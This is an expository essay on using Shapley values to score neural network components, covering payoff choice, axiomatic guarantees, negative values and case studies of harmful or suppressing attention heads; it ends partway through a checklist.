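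Subnetworks that lack many components can make confident mistakes. Ordinary training penalizes such mistakes in the complete network, but it doesn't train the network to give uncertain predictions when half of its components are missing. The values that replace the missing components' outputs can influence whether a subnetwork spreads probability evenly across classes or puts most of it on one, and the choice of these values matters much more for loss than for accuracy.

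When loss is the payoff, the sum of the Shapley values also depends on how confident the network is with all players removed. If ten classes are equally common, a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has a loss of at least 2.30 nats, which it reaches by guessing uniformly. Suppose that the network with all players removed instead gives one class a probability of 0.991 and each of the others 0.001. Its loss is then about 6.22. If the complete network has a loss of 0.10, the Shapley values add up to 6.12, compared with 2.20 for a uniform guess. The additional 3.92 nats are credit for making the output less extreme, which a component can do without distinguishing between images.

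Unbounded contributions also cause problems for sampling. Confidence bounds like those of Ghorbani and Zou require the range $R$ of a component's marginal contributions to be limited, which is true for accuracy but not for loss. Even if every subnetwork gives the right class a probability of at least one in a million, contributions can range from −13.8 to 13.8 nats, so $R$ is 27.6, which is very wide if all the values add up to only 2.20.

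### When accuracy and loss disagree

A component can improve accuracy while worsening loss. The table shows an invented case with two test examples and two possible answers. The network chooses the answer with the higher probability.

| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, example 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the right answer, example 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
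| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean loss (nats) | 0.511 | 0.592 |

The component corrects the network's answer on the second example, so its marginal contribution to accuracy is 0.5. But it also greatly lowers the probability of the correct answer on the first example. Loss rises more on the first example than it falls on the second, so the component's contribution to the reduction in loss is −0.081.

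If the component has the same effect in every coalition, these contributions are also its Shapley values. Someone who deletes all components with negative values would keep this one if the payoff is accuracy and delete it if the payoff is the reduction in loss. Conversely, a component that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.90 on one example and lowers it from 0.51 to 0.40 on the other has a negative value for accuracy and a positive one for the reduction in loss.

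Which payoff is better depends on how people use the network. The component in the table helps a program that sorts photographs by their most probable label, but not a language model that samples each word according to its probability. If the two examples were words sampled this way, the component would lower the average chance of choosing the right one from 65 to 55.5 percent.

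## Which guarantees survive and which are lost

Researchers who score network components disagree about how much of Shapley's theory still holds when the payoff is accuracy or loss. Stier and colleagues write that without superadditivity one can no longer derive symmetry, efficiency and additivity, and that researchers cannot combine several games on a network unless they find a superadditive payoff. Adamczewski and Park say that a payoff that is not monotone violates efficiency and that the resulting division of credit may not be unique, though it works well in their experiments. Ghorbani and Zou, by contrast, derive the null player property, symmetry and additivity from the formula alone, and argue that no other formula satisfies all three, whatever the performance measure.

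The Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity for every payoff, and no other rule satisfies all four. Ghorbani and Zou are right about this, except that they leave efficiency off their list and overlook the baseline. Monotone and superadditive payoffs provide separate guarantees, such as that no player receives less than it is worth alone. These guarantees are lost when the payoff is accuracy or loss.

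### Efficiency for every payoff

Take any order of arrival and let $S_k$ be the set of the first $k$ players, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_n = N$. The player in position $k$ earns $v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1})$, and the credits add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1})\right] = v(S_n) - v(S_0) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Every payoff between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total is therefore the same in every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. This holds even if the payoff falls when a player joins.

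Stier and colleagues' own example with three sellers confirms this. It is not superadditive, yet the Shapley values of 1.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C add up to the full 5. The credits are 1, 3 and 1 in the order A, B, C, and 2, 1 and 2 in the order B, C, A. The three-component network does the same for Adamczewski and Park's claim. Its payoff falls when C joins A, yet its values add up to 0.35, the payoff of the complete network.

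Adamczewski and Park may have meant a broader kind of efficiency, in which the players divide the highest payoff any coalition can reach. Shapley values may not satisfy this when the payoff is not monotone. For example, Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier was more accurate on the balanced photographs without its harmful filters, but the Shapley values divide the lower accuracy of the complete network, minus the baseline.

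But no additive rule could always divide the maximum. Suppose a network has one component, which corrects the answer on one image and spoils it on another. With the component, the payoff is 1 on the first image and -1 on the second, so it is 0 on both together. Without the component, the payoff is 0 in every case. The maximum is therefore 1 on the first image, 0 on the second, and 0 on both together. An additive rule must give the component the same total whether the images are scored separately or together, but dividing the maximum would give it 1 separately and 0 together.

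Ghorbani and Zou write that the values add up to $V(N)$, the performance of the full network. The telescoping sum shows that they add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$, which equals $V(N)$ only if performance is zero with every component removed. The difference is tiny for the accuracy of a classifier with a thousand classes, but Ghorbani and Zou also list loss as a possible measure. If the loss is 2.30 nats for the empty network and 0.10 for the full one, the values add up to −2.20, not 0.10.

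### The other three properties

A null player adds zero to every coalition, so its Shapley value, which averages those contributions, is also zero. Additivity holds because a player's marginal contribution under $v + w$ is its contribution under $v$ plus its contribution under $w$, and averaging preserves sums. Researchers can therefore combine games on a network even when the payoff isn't superadditive, as they do when they average single-image values over a test set.

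To prove symmetry, suppose that $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every coalition $T$ that contains neither, so that $v(T \cup \{i\}) = v(T \cup \{j\})$. The other coalitions that $i$ can join have the form $T \cup \{j\}$. Component $i$ adds $v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$ to such a coalition. By the assumption, this equals $v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\})$, which is what $j$ adds to $T \cup \{i\}$. The coalitions $T \cup \{i\}$ and $T \cup \{j\}$ are the same size, so they have the same weight, and $i$ and $j$ have equal Shapley values.

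Many other rules also have these three properties. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) shows what each of Shapley's axioms contributes to the derivation of the Shapley value. A probabilistic value is any average of a player's marginal contributions whose weights add up to 1. The leave-one-out effect and the Banzhaf index are both probabilistic values. *Value theory without efficiency* (Neyman, Dubey and Weber, 1979) characterizes all the rules that remain without the efficiency axiom. The table applies four of these averages to the three-component network, whose full payoff is 0.35.

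| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.163 | 0.163 | −0.063 | 0.263 |
| Shapley value | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.033 | 0.350 |

The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies the null player property, symmetry, additivity and efficiency, where efficiency means that the values add up to the total payoff. Ghorbani and Zou leave efficiency off their list of the properties that make the formula unique, although their proof uses it. The other three properties aren't enough, because doubling every Shapley value would preserve them.

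### No other rule has all four

The proof of uniqueness breaks a payoff into simple pieces. For each non-empty set of players $R$, let $w_R(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains all of $R$ and 0 otherwise. Every payoff with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a sum of these pieces,

$$v = \sum_{R \neq \varnothing} c_R\, w_R, \qquad c_R = \sum_{T \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

In the three-component network, the coefficients are 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. The pair A and B has a coefficient of −0.10, each pair that includes C has −0.15, and all three together have 0.35. When a pair's coefficient is negative, its size is how far the pair's payoff falls below the sum of its members' separate payoffs.

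In a game that consists of one piece, $c_R\, w_R$, the axioms leave no choice. Players outside $R$ are null players and get nothing. The members of $R$ are symmetric, so by efficiency each gets $c_R/|R|$. By additivity, a player's value in the whole game is the sum of its shares in the pieces, which for A gives

$$0.20 - \frac{0.10}{2} - \frac{0.15}{2} + \frac{0.35}{3} \approx 0.192.$$

Any rule with the four properties must give this number, so it must be the Shapley value.

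Restricting the axioms to superadditive games would have made the uniqueness proof longer. A piece with a negative coefficient and two or more players is not superadditive, because its members are worth less together than apart, so the restricted axioms would not apply to it directly. One would first have to move such pieces to the other side of the equation. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) gives a simple proof for all games, superadditive or not, which settles Adamczewski and Park's doubt about uniqueness.

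Dubey also found that Shapley's axioms can fail to determine a unique value when payoffs are restricted to a well-behaved class. In a simple game every payoff is 0 or 1. An example is a network's accuracy on one image, provided the empty network gets that image wrong. The axioms determine a unique value on the class of all simple games, but not on the monotone simple games alone or the superadditive ones alone. For those two classes, Dubey recovered the Shapley value by replacing one axiom with a variant.

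Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a game even when they are applied only to that game, its subgames, and the games obtained by adding and subtracting these. A subgame is the game that remains when some players are permanently removed, which here means the same network without some of its components. These games are enough because the pieces are combinations of subgames. For example, the piece for A and B is the subgame with only A and B, minus the subgame with only A, minus the subgame with only B. The result largely answers the objection that the theorem requires a rule to behave well on every conceivable payoff, including ones that no network could produce.

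Even additivity is not needed to characterize the Shapley value uniquely. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if player $i$ contributes at least as much to every coalition under $v$ as under $w$, its value under $v$ must be at least its value under $w$. For example, if an attention head adds at least as much accuracy on one test set as on another in every subnetwork, its value on the first test set cannot be lower. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only symmetric, efficient rule with this property.

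Young works with superadditive games, so he has to check that the games he constructs in the proof are also superadditive. The argument for arbitrary payoffs is shorter and uses induction on the number of pieces with non-zero coefficients.

1. If there are no such pieces, every payoff is zero, and symmetry and efficiency give every player zero.
2. If some piece does not involve player $i$, delete it. None of $i$'s marginal contributions changes, so by strong monotonicity its value does not change either, and the smaller game has already fixed that value.
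3. The players who belong to every piece are symmetric, so they share equally whatever is left.

### Receiving less than one is worth alone

With a monotone payoff, a Shapley value cannot be negative, because it is an average of marginal contributions that are all zero or more. Accuracy and loss need not be monotone, so Shapley values based on them can be negative, as C's value of −0.033 is.

A much weaker lower limit remains. Stier proves that if every payoff lies between 0 and 1, no Shapley value can fall below $-(n-1)/n$. A player who arrives first cannot lower a payoff of zero, and in each of the other $n-1$ positions it can lower the payoff by at most 1. With baseline-subtracted accuracy, the first player can lower the payoff by up to $m(\varnothing)$, so the limit is slightly lower, at $-(n-1+m(\varnothing))/n$. Stier reports that the values he observed almost never came close to his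 limit.

Superadditive payoffs guarantee individual rationality, which means that every player receives at least what it is worth alone. If $S$ does not contain $i$, superadditivity gives

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ge v(\{i\}),$$

and an average of numbers that are all at least $v(\{i\})$ is at least $v(\{i\})$ too.

In the three-component network, A is worth 0.20 alone but has a Shapley value of 0.192. In Stier and colleagues' game, C is worth 2 alone but receives 1.5. The redundant components P and Q are each worth 0.40 alone but receive 0.20.

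A different formula would not help in any of these cases. P and Q would need 0.80 between them, but there is only 0.40 to divide. A and B would need 0.40 and C at least zero, but the complete network's payoff is 0.35. Stier's three sellers could be satisfied individually, but only by giving 1 to A, 2 to B and 2 to C. A and B would then have 3 between them, although they can earn 4 by themselves.

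### Convex payoffs and the core

Game theorists extend the idea of individual rationality from single players to groups. The core is the set of divisions $x$ that hand out exactly $v(N)$ and leave no coalition with less than it could earn by itself:

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N.$$

The core of the three-component game is empty, because the payoffs that A, B and C get alone add up to 0.40, and the total to divide is only 0.35. The core of the three sellers' game is also empty.

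A payoff is convex if a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \le v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

Shapley proved in 1971 that in a convex game his value lies in the core, so the members of any coalition $S$ together get at least $v(S)$. In any order of arrival, each member of $S$ joins the members of $S$ that arrived earlier, and perhaps other players too. By convexity, its credit is at least what it would have added to those earlier members of $S$ alone. These lower bounds sum to $v(S)$, so the total credit of $S$ is at least $v(S)$ in every order, and therefore on average.

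Superadditivity does not guarantee that the Shapley value lies in the core. The glove game is superadditive, but the Shapley value gives the left-hand maker and one right-hand maker a combined 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, although they could earn 1 without the third player. The only division in the core gives everything to the left-hand maker.

When loss is the payoff, the game tends to be the opposite of convex. In the earlier example of two components that only add evidence, each is worth 0.61 nats alone but receives 0.50. If each component's contribution always shrinks as the coalition grows, the inequality in the proof above reverses, and every coalition receives at most what it is worth alone.

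### Components that cannot leave

Economists care about the core because people can leave a group. If two partners receive less than they could earn in a firm of their own, they have a reason to start one, and the larger group may break up. Filters cannot leave a network, so a division of accuracy outside the core does not put the network at risk.

For network components, membership of the core would even be a disadvantage. In any core division, the players other than $i$ receive at least $v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which leaves at most

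$$x_i \le v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

for $i$. The right-hand side is the leave-one-out effect. A core division therefore gives nothing to a component that has a perfect backup, and researchers turned to the Shapley value to avoid exactly that. In the glove game, the core division and the leave-one-out effects are identical.

The Security Council game, which Stier works through, has the same pattern on a larger scale. A motion that all fifteen members support would still pass without any single one of the ten rotating members, so a division in the core gives those ten nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them 4/2145, or about 0.2 percent, and each permanent member 421/2145, or about 19.6 percent.

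The lost guarantees matter to anyone who adds up values to predict a subnetwork's performance. One of Stier and colleagues' pruning strategies sorts the neurons by Shapley value and deletes them, starting with the lowest, as long as the deleted values sum to less than a chosen limit. Efficiency lets us interpret that limit as a share of the total payoff, but it does not determine how much performance will drop after the deletion.

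If contributions always shrink as the coalition grows, the sum is a safe limit. The remaining components are then worth at least the sum of their values, so the loss in payoff is at most the sum of the deleted values. With a convex payoff the inequality points the other way, and the deletion costs at least that sum. Accuracy satisfies neither condition in general, and the three-component network misses in both directions:

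| Components deleted | Sum of their values | Actual drop in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C | −0.033 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.192 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.158 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.383 | 0.35 |

In a large network, one filter by itself is worth almost nothing, so individual rationality requires little more than a nonnegative Shapley value for each filter.

### Whether the axioms answer the right question

A score can satisfy all four axioms and still be unhelpful. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the mathematical properties of Shapley values are attractive in game theory but do not solve the problem of measuring importance. In the games they discuss, the players are a model's input features, and the payoff of a set of features is the model's expected prediction when only those features are known.

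Their clearest example is a model that multiplies its $d$ inputs,

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d,$$

where the inputs are independent and each has a mean of zero. If even one input is unknown, the expected product is zero. The payoff is therefore zero for every coalition except the complete one, and each input receives $f(x)/d$, whatever its size. With inputs of 1, 2 and 50, the product is 100 and each input gets 33.3.

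In a network without skip connections, only the complete chain of layers scores above the baseline, so the Shapley values also split the gain equally among the layers. If ten layers together gain 0.80, each gets 0.08, whatever the layers compute. These values show that the chain needs every layer, but not which layer does the most.

Equal shares are less clearly wrong for the product. Increasing any of the three inputs by 1 percent increases the product by 1 percent, so the inputs matter equally in proportional terms. Increasing an input by one unit adds 100 to the product for the input of 1, 50 for the input of 2 and only 2 for the input of 50, which reverses the ranking by size. The example still shows that "how important is this input?" has several reasonable answers, and that the axioms determine one of them regardless of which the user wanted.

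Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, quoting the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" but less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games often has no particular meaning. This objection is weaker when the payoff is a network's accuracy, because accuracy is an average over single-image games. Replacing additivity with Young's strong monotonicity also gives the same formula.

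Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain events. In one example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle at that temperature has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues regard this as fundamentally at odds with splitting the credit among all three. The example has the same structure as the glove game, so if long wings count as a payoff of 1, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The two small shares may distract someone who wants a short explanation, but for someone deciding which components to delete, they are a useful warning against deleting both members of such a pair.

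A high Shapley value also does not tell the user which way to change the input or component. Suppose a model has one input and the output $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output reaches its maximum of 2, so the input receives a value of 2, but raising it further would lower the output. Likewise, amplifying a head with a large positive Shapley value may do harm, because the game only compares having the head at its trained strength with not having it.

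Kumar and colleagues conclude that researchers should design measures for particular uses instead of relying on mathematical correctness. The pruning results support this conclusion. Few people who prune a network need to know a component's average effect over subnetworks of every size. In Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues' one-off ranking, the index aimed at the target size beat the Shapley value, even though that index does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

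## What a negative value means

A component has a negative Shapley value if adding it lowers the payoff on average over all the orders in which the components can join. The value applies only to the payoff, test examples and ablation method used to compute it, but researchers often interpret it more broadly. Held and Yang write that Shapley values "map harmful components clearly to negative values", and they delete attention heads on that basis. Fakhar and colleagues compare the players to musicians in an orchestra, and expect unprofessional musicians who introduce errors to get negative values because the performance improves without them.

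A component that hurts performance in every combination of components it joins has a negative Shapley value. But a negative value doesn't imply that the component always hurts, and removing it from the full network may make performance worse.

### The average and the complete network

As before, let $c_i(s)$ be the average marginal contribution of component $i$ to coalitions of $s$ other components. The Shapley value is the mean of these averages:

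$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} c_i(s).$$

Deleting $i$ from the complete network changes performance by the last term alone, $c_i(n-1)$. The other $n-1$ terms measure the effect of $i$ in networks that already lack at least one other component.

Component C in the three-component example has a negative value, yet the complete network is less accurate without it. The value is negative because C does harm when A or B is missing. This is useful to know after deleting A, because B is more accurate alone (0.70) than with C (0.55). But if A and B are both staying in the network, the negative value only justifies checking C, not deleting it.

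In a larger network, the last term has even less weight. Suppose one of 144 heads lowers accuracy by 0.001 on average at every coalition size except the last, but removing it from the complete network lowers accuracy by 0.14. The terms add up to $143 \times (-0.001) + 0.14 = -0.003$, so the head has a slightly negative value although the network depends on it. With the signs reversed, a head could have a positive value and still lower the complete network's accuracy by 0.14. Deleting every component with a negative value can therefore remove useful components and leave harmful ones in place.

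Stier and colleagues quote an interpretation from decision theory, where the players are the criteria for a decision. On this reading, a criterion with a positive value is a benefit and one with a negative value is a cost, but only "in average". Cardin and Giove show in *Aggregation functions with non-monotonic measures* (2008) that the Shapley value can fail to represent a criterion's relative importance if the payoff is not monotone, and they propose a different index.

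A small negative value can result from cancellation. A component that raises the payoff by 0.20 in half of the coalitions, by Shapley weight, and lowers it by 0.20 in the other half has a value of zero, the same as a null player. If the decreases carry slightly more weight, the value is slightly negative. A value of −0.002 can therefore come from a component with almost no effect or from one with large effects in both directions.

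### How negative a value can be

Cardin and Giove put the lowest possible Shapley value at −1 when every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Stier tightened this slightly, to $-(n-1)/n$ when the empty coalition is worth 0. Only one game reaches Stier's limit, the one in which every non-empty coalition without player $i$ is worth 1 and every coalition with $i$ is worth 0. Player $i$ then reduces the payoff from 1 to 0 whenever it joins a non-empty coalition. The complete coalition is worth 0, so by efficiency and symmetry each of the other players has a value of $1/n$. The equation for this game in Stier's thesis appears to swap the payoffs, giving 0 to coalitions without $i$ and 1 to coalitions with $i$. In that game $i$ would have the highest possible value, 1. The sentence before the equation describes the minimum correctly.

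The limit is little help in practice. For 144 heads it is −0.993, while the average value per head in Held and Yang's English task was probably about 0.0035. When the payoff is the reduction in cross-entropy loss, there is no such limit, because the loss has no maximum.

Stier hoped that semi-monotonicity, the hypothesis that the average payoff rises with coalition size, would make network games behave more like monotone ones. It would rule out the extreme game above, where larger coalitions are more likely to contain $i$ and so are worth less on average. But it restricts only the average over all components. Suppose that 143 heads each add 0.003 to every coalition and one head takes 0.10 from every coalition. Each extra head then changes the average payoff by

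$$\frac{143 \times 0.003 - 0.10}{144} \approx 0.0023,$$

so the game is semi-monotone. The one bad head still has a value of −0.10, and the network would be better without it in any combination.

### Heads that harm a multilingual model

The most direct evidence that components are harmful is that a network does better on new data without them. Held and Yang found such evidence in XLM-R. Adding languages to a multilingual model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at all of them, which researchers usually attribute to limited capacity. Held and Yang suspected instead that some heads specialize in patterns specific to certain languages and add noise when the model processes others.

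They trained the model for each task on English data only. For each language, they then computed each head's value on 512 development examples, deleted the heads whose values were reliably negative, and measured accuracy on separate test data without further training. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads either at random, averaging over ten random choices, or by a gradient-based score.

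In the first task, XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Held and Yang deleted between four and nine heads per language. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 12. Removing heads at random lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili. Choosing heads by the gradient-based score raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, though it matched the Shapley values on Chinese and Hindi.

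The second task was labelling words with their parts of speech. Seven of the 13 languages, including English, had no heads with reliably negative values. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for the other six.

| Language | Heads removed | Complete model | Random removal | Gradient-based removal | Removal of negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
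| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The average gain across the six languages is 3.4 points, but only 1.6 without Chinese. Chinese gained 12.4 points, of which 5.1 came from removing any 18 heads. The other 7.3 points came from the choice of heads, which is still a large effect.

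The Chinese result also counts against semi-monotonicity. Models with 126 randomly chosen heads got 55.3 percent right on average, compared with 50.2 percent for the complete model with 144. Unless the ten random choices were unrepresentative, the average payoff must decrease at some point as heads are added from 126 to 144. Stier's hypothesis may hold better when the test data resemble the training data, which they did not here.

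Held and Yang deleted the 18 heads together, so the gain shows that the set was harmful, but not that each head was. Removing heads one at a time gives more detailed evidence. When this was done on XNLI, starting with the most negative head, the model stayed more accurate than the full model for the first six removals.

Pruning by Held and Yang's truncated scores also gave an accuracy 1.6 points higher, on average over all levels of pruning, than pruning by plain Monte Carlo estimates of the Shapley values. But the two versions also allocated samples differently, so truncation may not explain the whole difference.

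A later experiment found a much less consistent relation between sign and harm. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scored heads with SHAP, a family of methods that usually applies Shapley's formula to the inputs of a predictive model. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values raised accuracy whether the values were positive or negative. On one task, this gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions.

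Zeroing more heads made performance collapse. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this happened after zeroing 100 to 200 heads with negative values, depending on the task, or 200 to 400 with positive values. If negative values reliably marked harmful heads, one would expect the collapse to come later when those heads were zeroed. The paper suggests that circuits compete for resources within the model and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but adds that this needs more research. SHAP values are not necessarily computed by removing heads, so the result is only indirect evidence about the sign of ablation-based values.

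### Harm in one language and not another

The fifth head in XLM-R's sixth layer has a positive value for Swahili on XNLI and a strongly negative one for all 14 other languages. The model and the task are the same, and the test sentences are translations of one another, so only the language differs.

Held and Yang examined which words the head connects. In one Swahili example, it linked the endings of two forms of "I live", one habitual and one in the present tense. They treat attention to the separator symbols between sentences as a sign that a head's learned pattern does not apply to the input. By that criterion, the pattern did not apply to 56 percent of Swahili inputs and 41 percent of inputs in other languages. They suggest that the head detects an infrequent pattern in Swahili and more often adds noise elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one example and one summary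 statistic, and Held and Yang call for a more systematic analysis.

To test how much the Swahili exception matters, Held and Yang also deleted the four heads with negative values for English in every language. Most languages gained about as much as they had from deleting their own negative heads, and German gained more, reaching 79.4 percent rather than 78.3. Held and Yang credit much of this to removing the fifth head in layer six, one of the two most negative heads in every language but Swahili. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 63.3 percent, a difference of about five sentence pairs in 5,000. Either the head helps little or not at all in Swahili, or removing the other three heads made up for its loss.

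Pooling the languages would have hidden the exception. Because Shapley values are additive, a head's value on an equal mixture of the 15 languages is the average of its 15 separate values, and this head's average is negative.

The number of negative heads also differed by task. Held and Yang found four for English on XNLI and none on part-of-speech labelling. However, they trained the model separately for each task, so the heads had different weights, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the payoff.

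### Heads that hold other heads back

A component can lower the score on a narrow test because its function is to restrain other components. The best-studied case is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2-small, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined on ordinary web text. The paper's measurements use logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities.

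They describe the head's main role in three steps.

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

McDougall and colleagues replaced the head with a version that could only suppress copies, and this version retained 76.9 percent of the original's effect on the model's predictions. The head is useful on ordinary text because suppressing copies lowers the model's loss there.

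On the sentences about Mary and John, the same head lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary", because three other heads have copied that name from earlier in the sentence. The reduction is too small to change the model's first choice. Researchers who had studied only such narrow tasks therefore found "negative heads" that systematically favored the wrong answer, but had no explanation for why a trained model would contain them.

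The head's effect also depends on which other heads are present. If the three copying heads are absent, it has less to suppress, so it reduces the margin between the two names by less. McDougall and colleagues found that this head and a second suppressing head in layer 11 account for 39 percent of the compensation that follows removal of the copying heads. When either suppressing head is absent, the other suppresses more, so the effect of removing only one understates their combined effect.

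McDougall and colleagues did not compute Shapley values, but an invented model with two heads shows what to expect. The model chooses between a word that has already appeared and a new one, and with both heads removed it gives each a probability of 0.5. The copying head adds 3 to the log-odds of the repeated word. The suppressing head subtracts 2, but only if the copying head is active. The repeated word is correct 70 percent of the time on ordinary text and always correct on a narrow test. The payoff is the reduction in loss, in nats.

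| | Ordinary text | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the copying head alone | −0.255 | 0.645 |
| Payoff of the suppressing head alone | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of both | 0.080 | 0.380 |
| Shapley value of the copying head | −0.088 | 0.512 |
| Shapley value of the suppressing head | 0.168 | −0.132 |

The suppressing head looks harmful on the narrow test, where deleting it would improve the score. But it has a positive value on ordinary text, because it corrects the copying head's overconfidence. The copying head alone gives the repeated word a probability of 0.95 when 0.70 would be right, so it incurs a large loss when the new word comes instead.

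The copying head has the negative value on ordinary text, but it should also be kept, because removing it would lower the payoff from 0.080 to zero. It lowers the payoff only when the suppressing head is absent, and the Shapley value gives that case half the weight. If accuracy were the payoff, the suppressing head would be a null player on both tests, because it never changes which word is more probable.

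Measurements on GPT-2-small are consistent with this account. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's predicted probabilities with how often its predictions were right. Their graph shows that head 7 in layer 10 reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it.

 

According to the text beside the graph, however, removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would mean the head raises confidence. The graph fits the other evidence better, since the head also spreads the model's probability over more words. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

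*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in small models trained to sort lists. The suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and does not receive its output, so it can't be correcting a specific error. It seems to support the dominant copying head by slightly adjusting its output.

The role of a head can also change during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested saved copies of Pythia models from throughout training on the sentences about Mary and John. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its loss on general text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

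Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's in this model, and by smaller amounts in three others. A different head lowers the wrong name's logit in the fully trained model, but at step 2,000 it directed less than 1 percent of its attention to the repeated mention of the name and contributed almost nothing. Putting the mature version of this head into the early models recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that training eventually brought.

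So suppression hurts on this task in GPT-2-small, where the head lowers the correct name's logit, and helps in Pythia, where it lowers the wrong name's. These are also measurements of logits, but they suggest that a head's Shapley value on such a task could change between an early checkpoint and the final model, even while the model steadily improves overall.

Other methods that label heads as harmful have the same ambiguity. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) gives each head an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates on a task, once with pressure to keep them open and once with pressure to close them. A head whose gate closes even under pressure to stay open counts as "interfering". *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the method's categories to confident errors. Because the gates are trained together, the method searches for a good combination of heads, whereas Shapley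 values average over all combinations. But the label depends on the task, and a head that suppresses copying could count as interfering on a task where copying gives the right answer.

### Negative values produced by the method

Sampling error can make a useless or mildly useful component look harmful, especially if the component was picked for its low estimate. If all 144 heads had a true value of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.001, the lowest estimate would typically be about −0.0026, which looks like a clear result on its own. A new estimate for the same head would be centred on zero, so drawing new samples is a better test than reanalysing the old ones.

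A component's Shapley value can also be negative because of what replaces the absent components. For example, a classifier might choose class 1 if its components' outputs add up to more than zero and class 2 otherwise, with the two classes equally common.

- Component E outputs 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2.
- Component F outputs 2 for class 1 and −2 for class 2.
- Component G outputs 1.5 for every input.

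The complete classifier is always right, and it would still be right without G. If absent components output zero, E alone is also always right. But when G joins E, the sum is positive for both classes, and accuracy drops to 0.50. Adding G to any other coalition doesn't change accuracy. The coalition that contains only E has a weight of 1/6, so G's Shapley value is $-0.50/6 \approx -0.083$.

If absent components output their means instead, G is a null player, because its output always equals its mean. Its negative value came entirely from zeroing, which removes F's signal and leaves too little to oppose G's constant push towards class 1. In a real network, unfamiliar signals in damaged subnetworks can have similar effects that are harder to recognize.

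Dahiya and Blondin point out that replacing an output with one from another sentence can carry a different name into the model if that sentence contains one. The model might then seem to improve because the new name competes with the wrong answer, not because a harmful signal was removed. They therefore averaged each head's output over many sentences in which no name was repeated, and used different names and sentence patterns for the test.

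They also checked whether the right name gained on a third name that did not appear in the sentence, since the margin between the right and wrong names can grow just because the wrong one falls. The right name gained on the third name in all four models, but the confidence interval that allowed for variation between sentence patterns excluded zero in only two of them.

### Checks before calling a component harmful

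The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and an early one often settles the matter.

1. **Check the sign convention.** Make sure that a higher payoff means better performance and that the empty coalition is worth zero. Raw loss reverses every sign, and an unsubtracted baseline can hide a negative value. Note whether the estimate is truncated.
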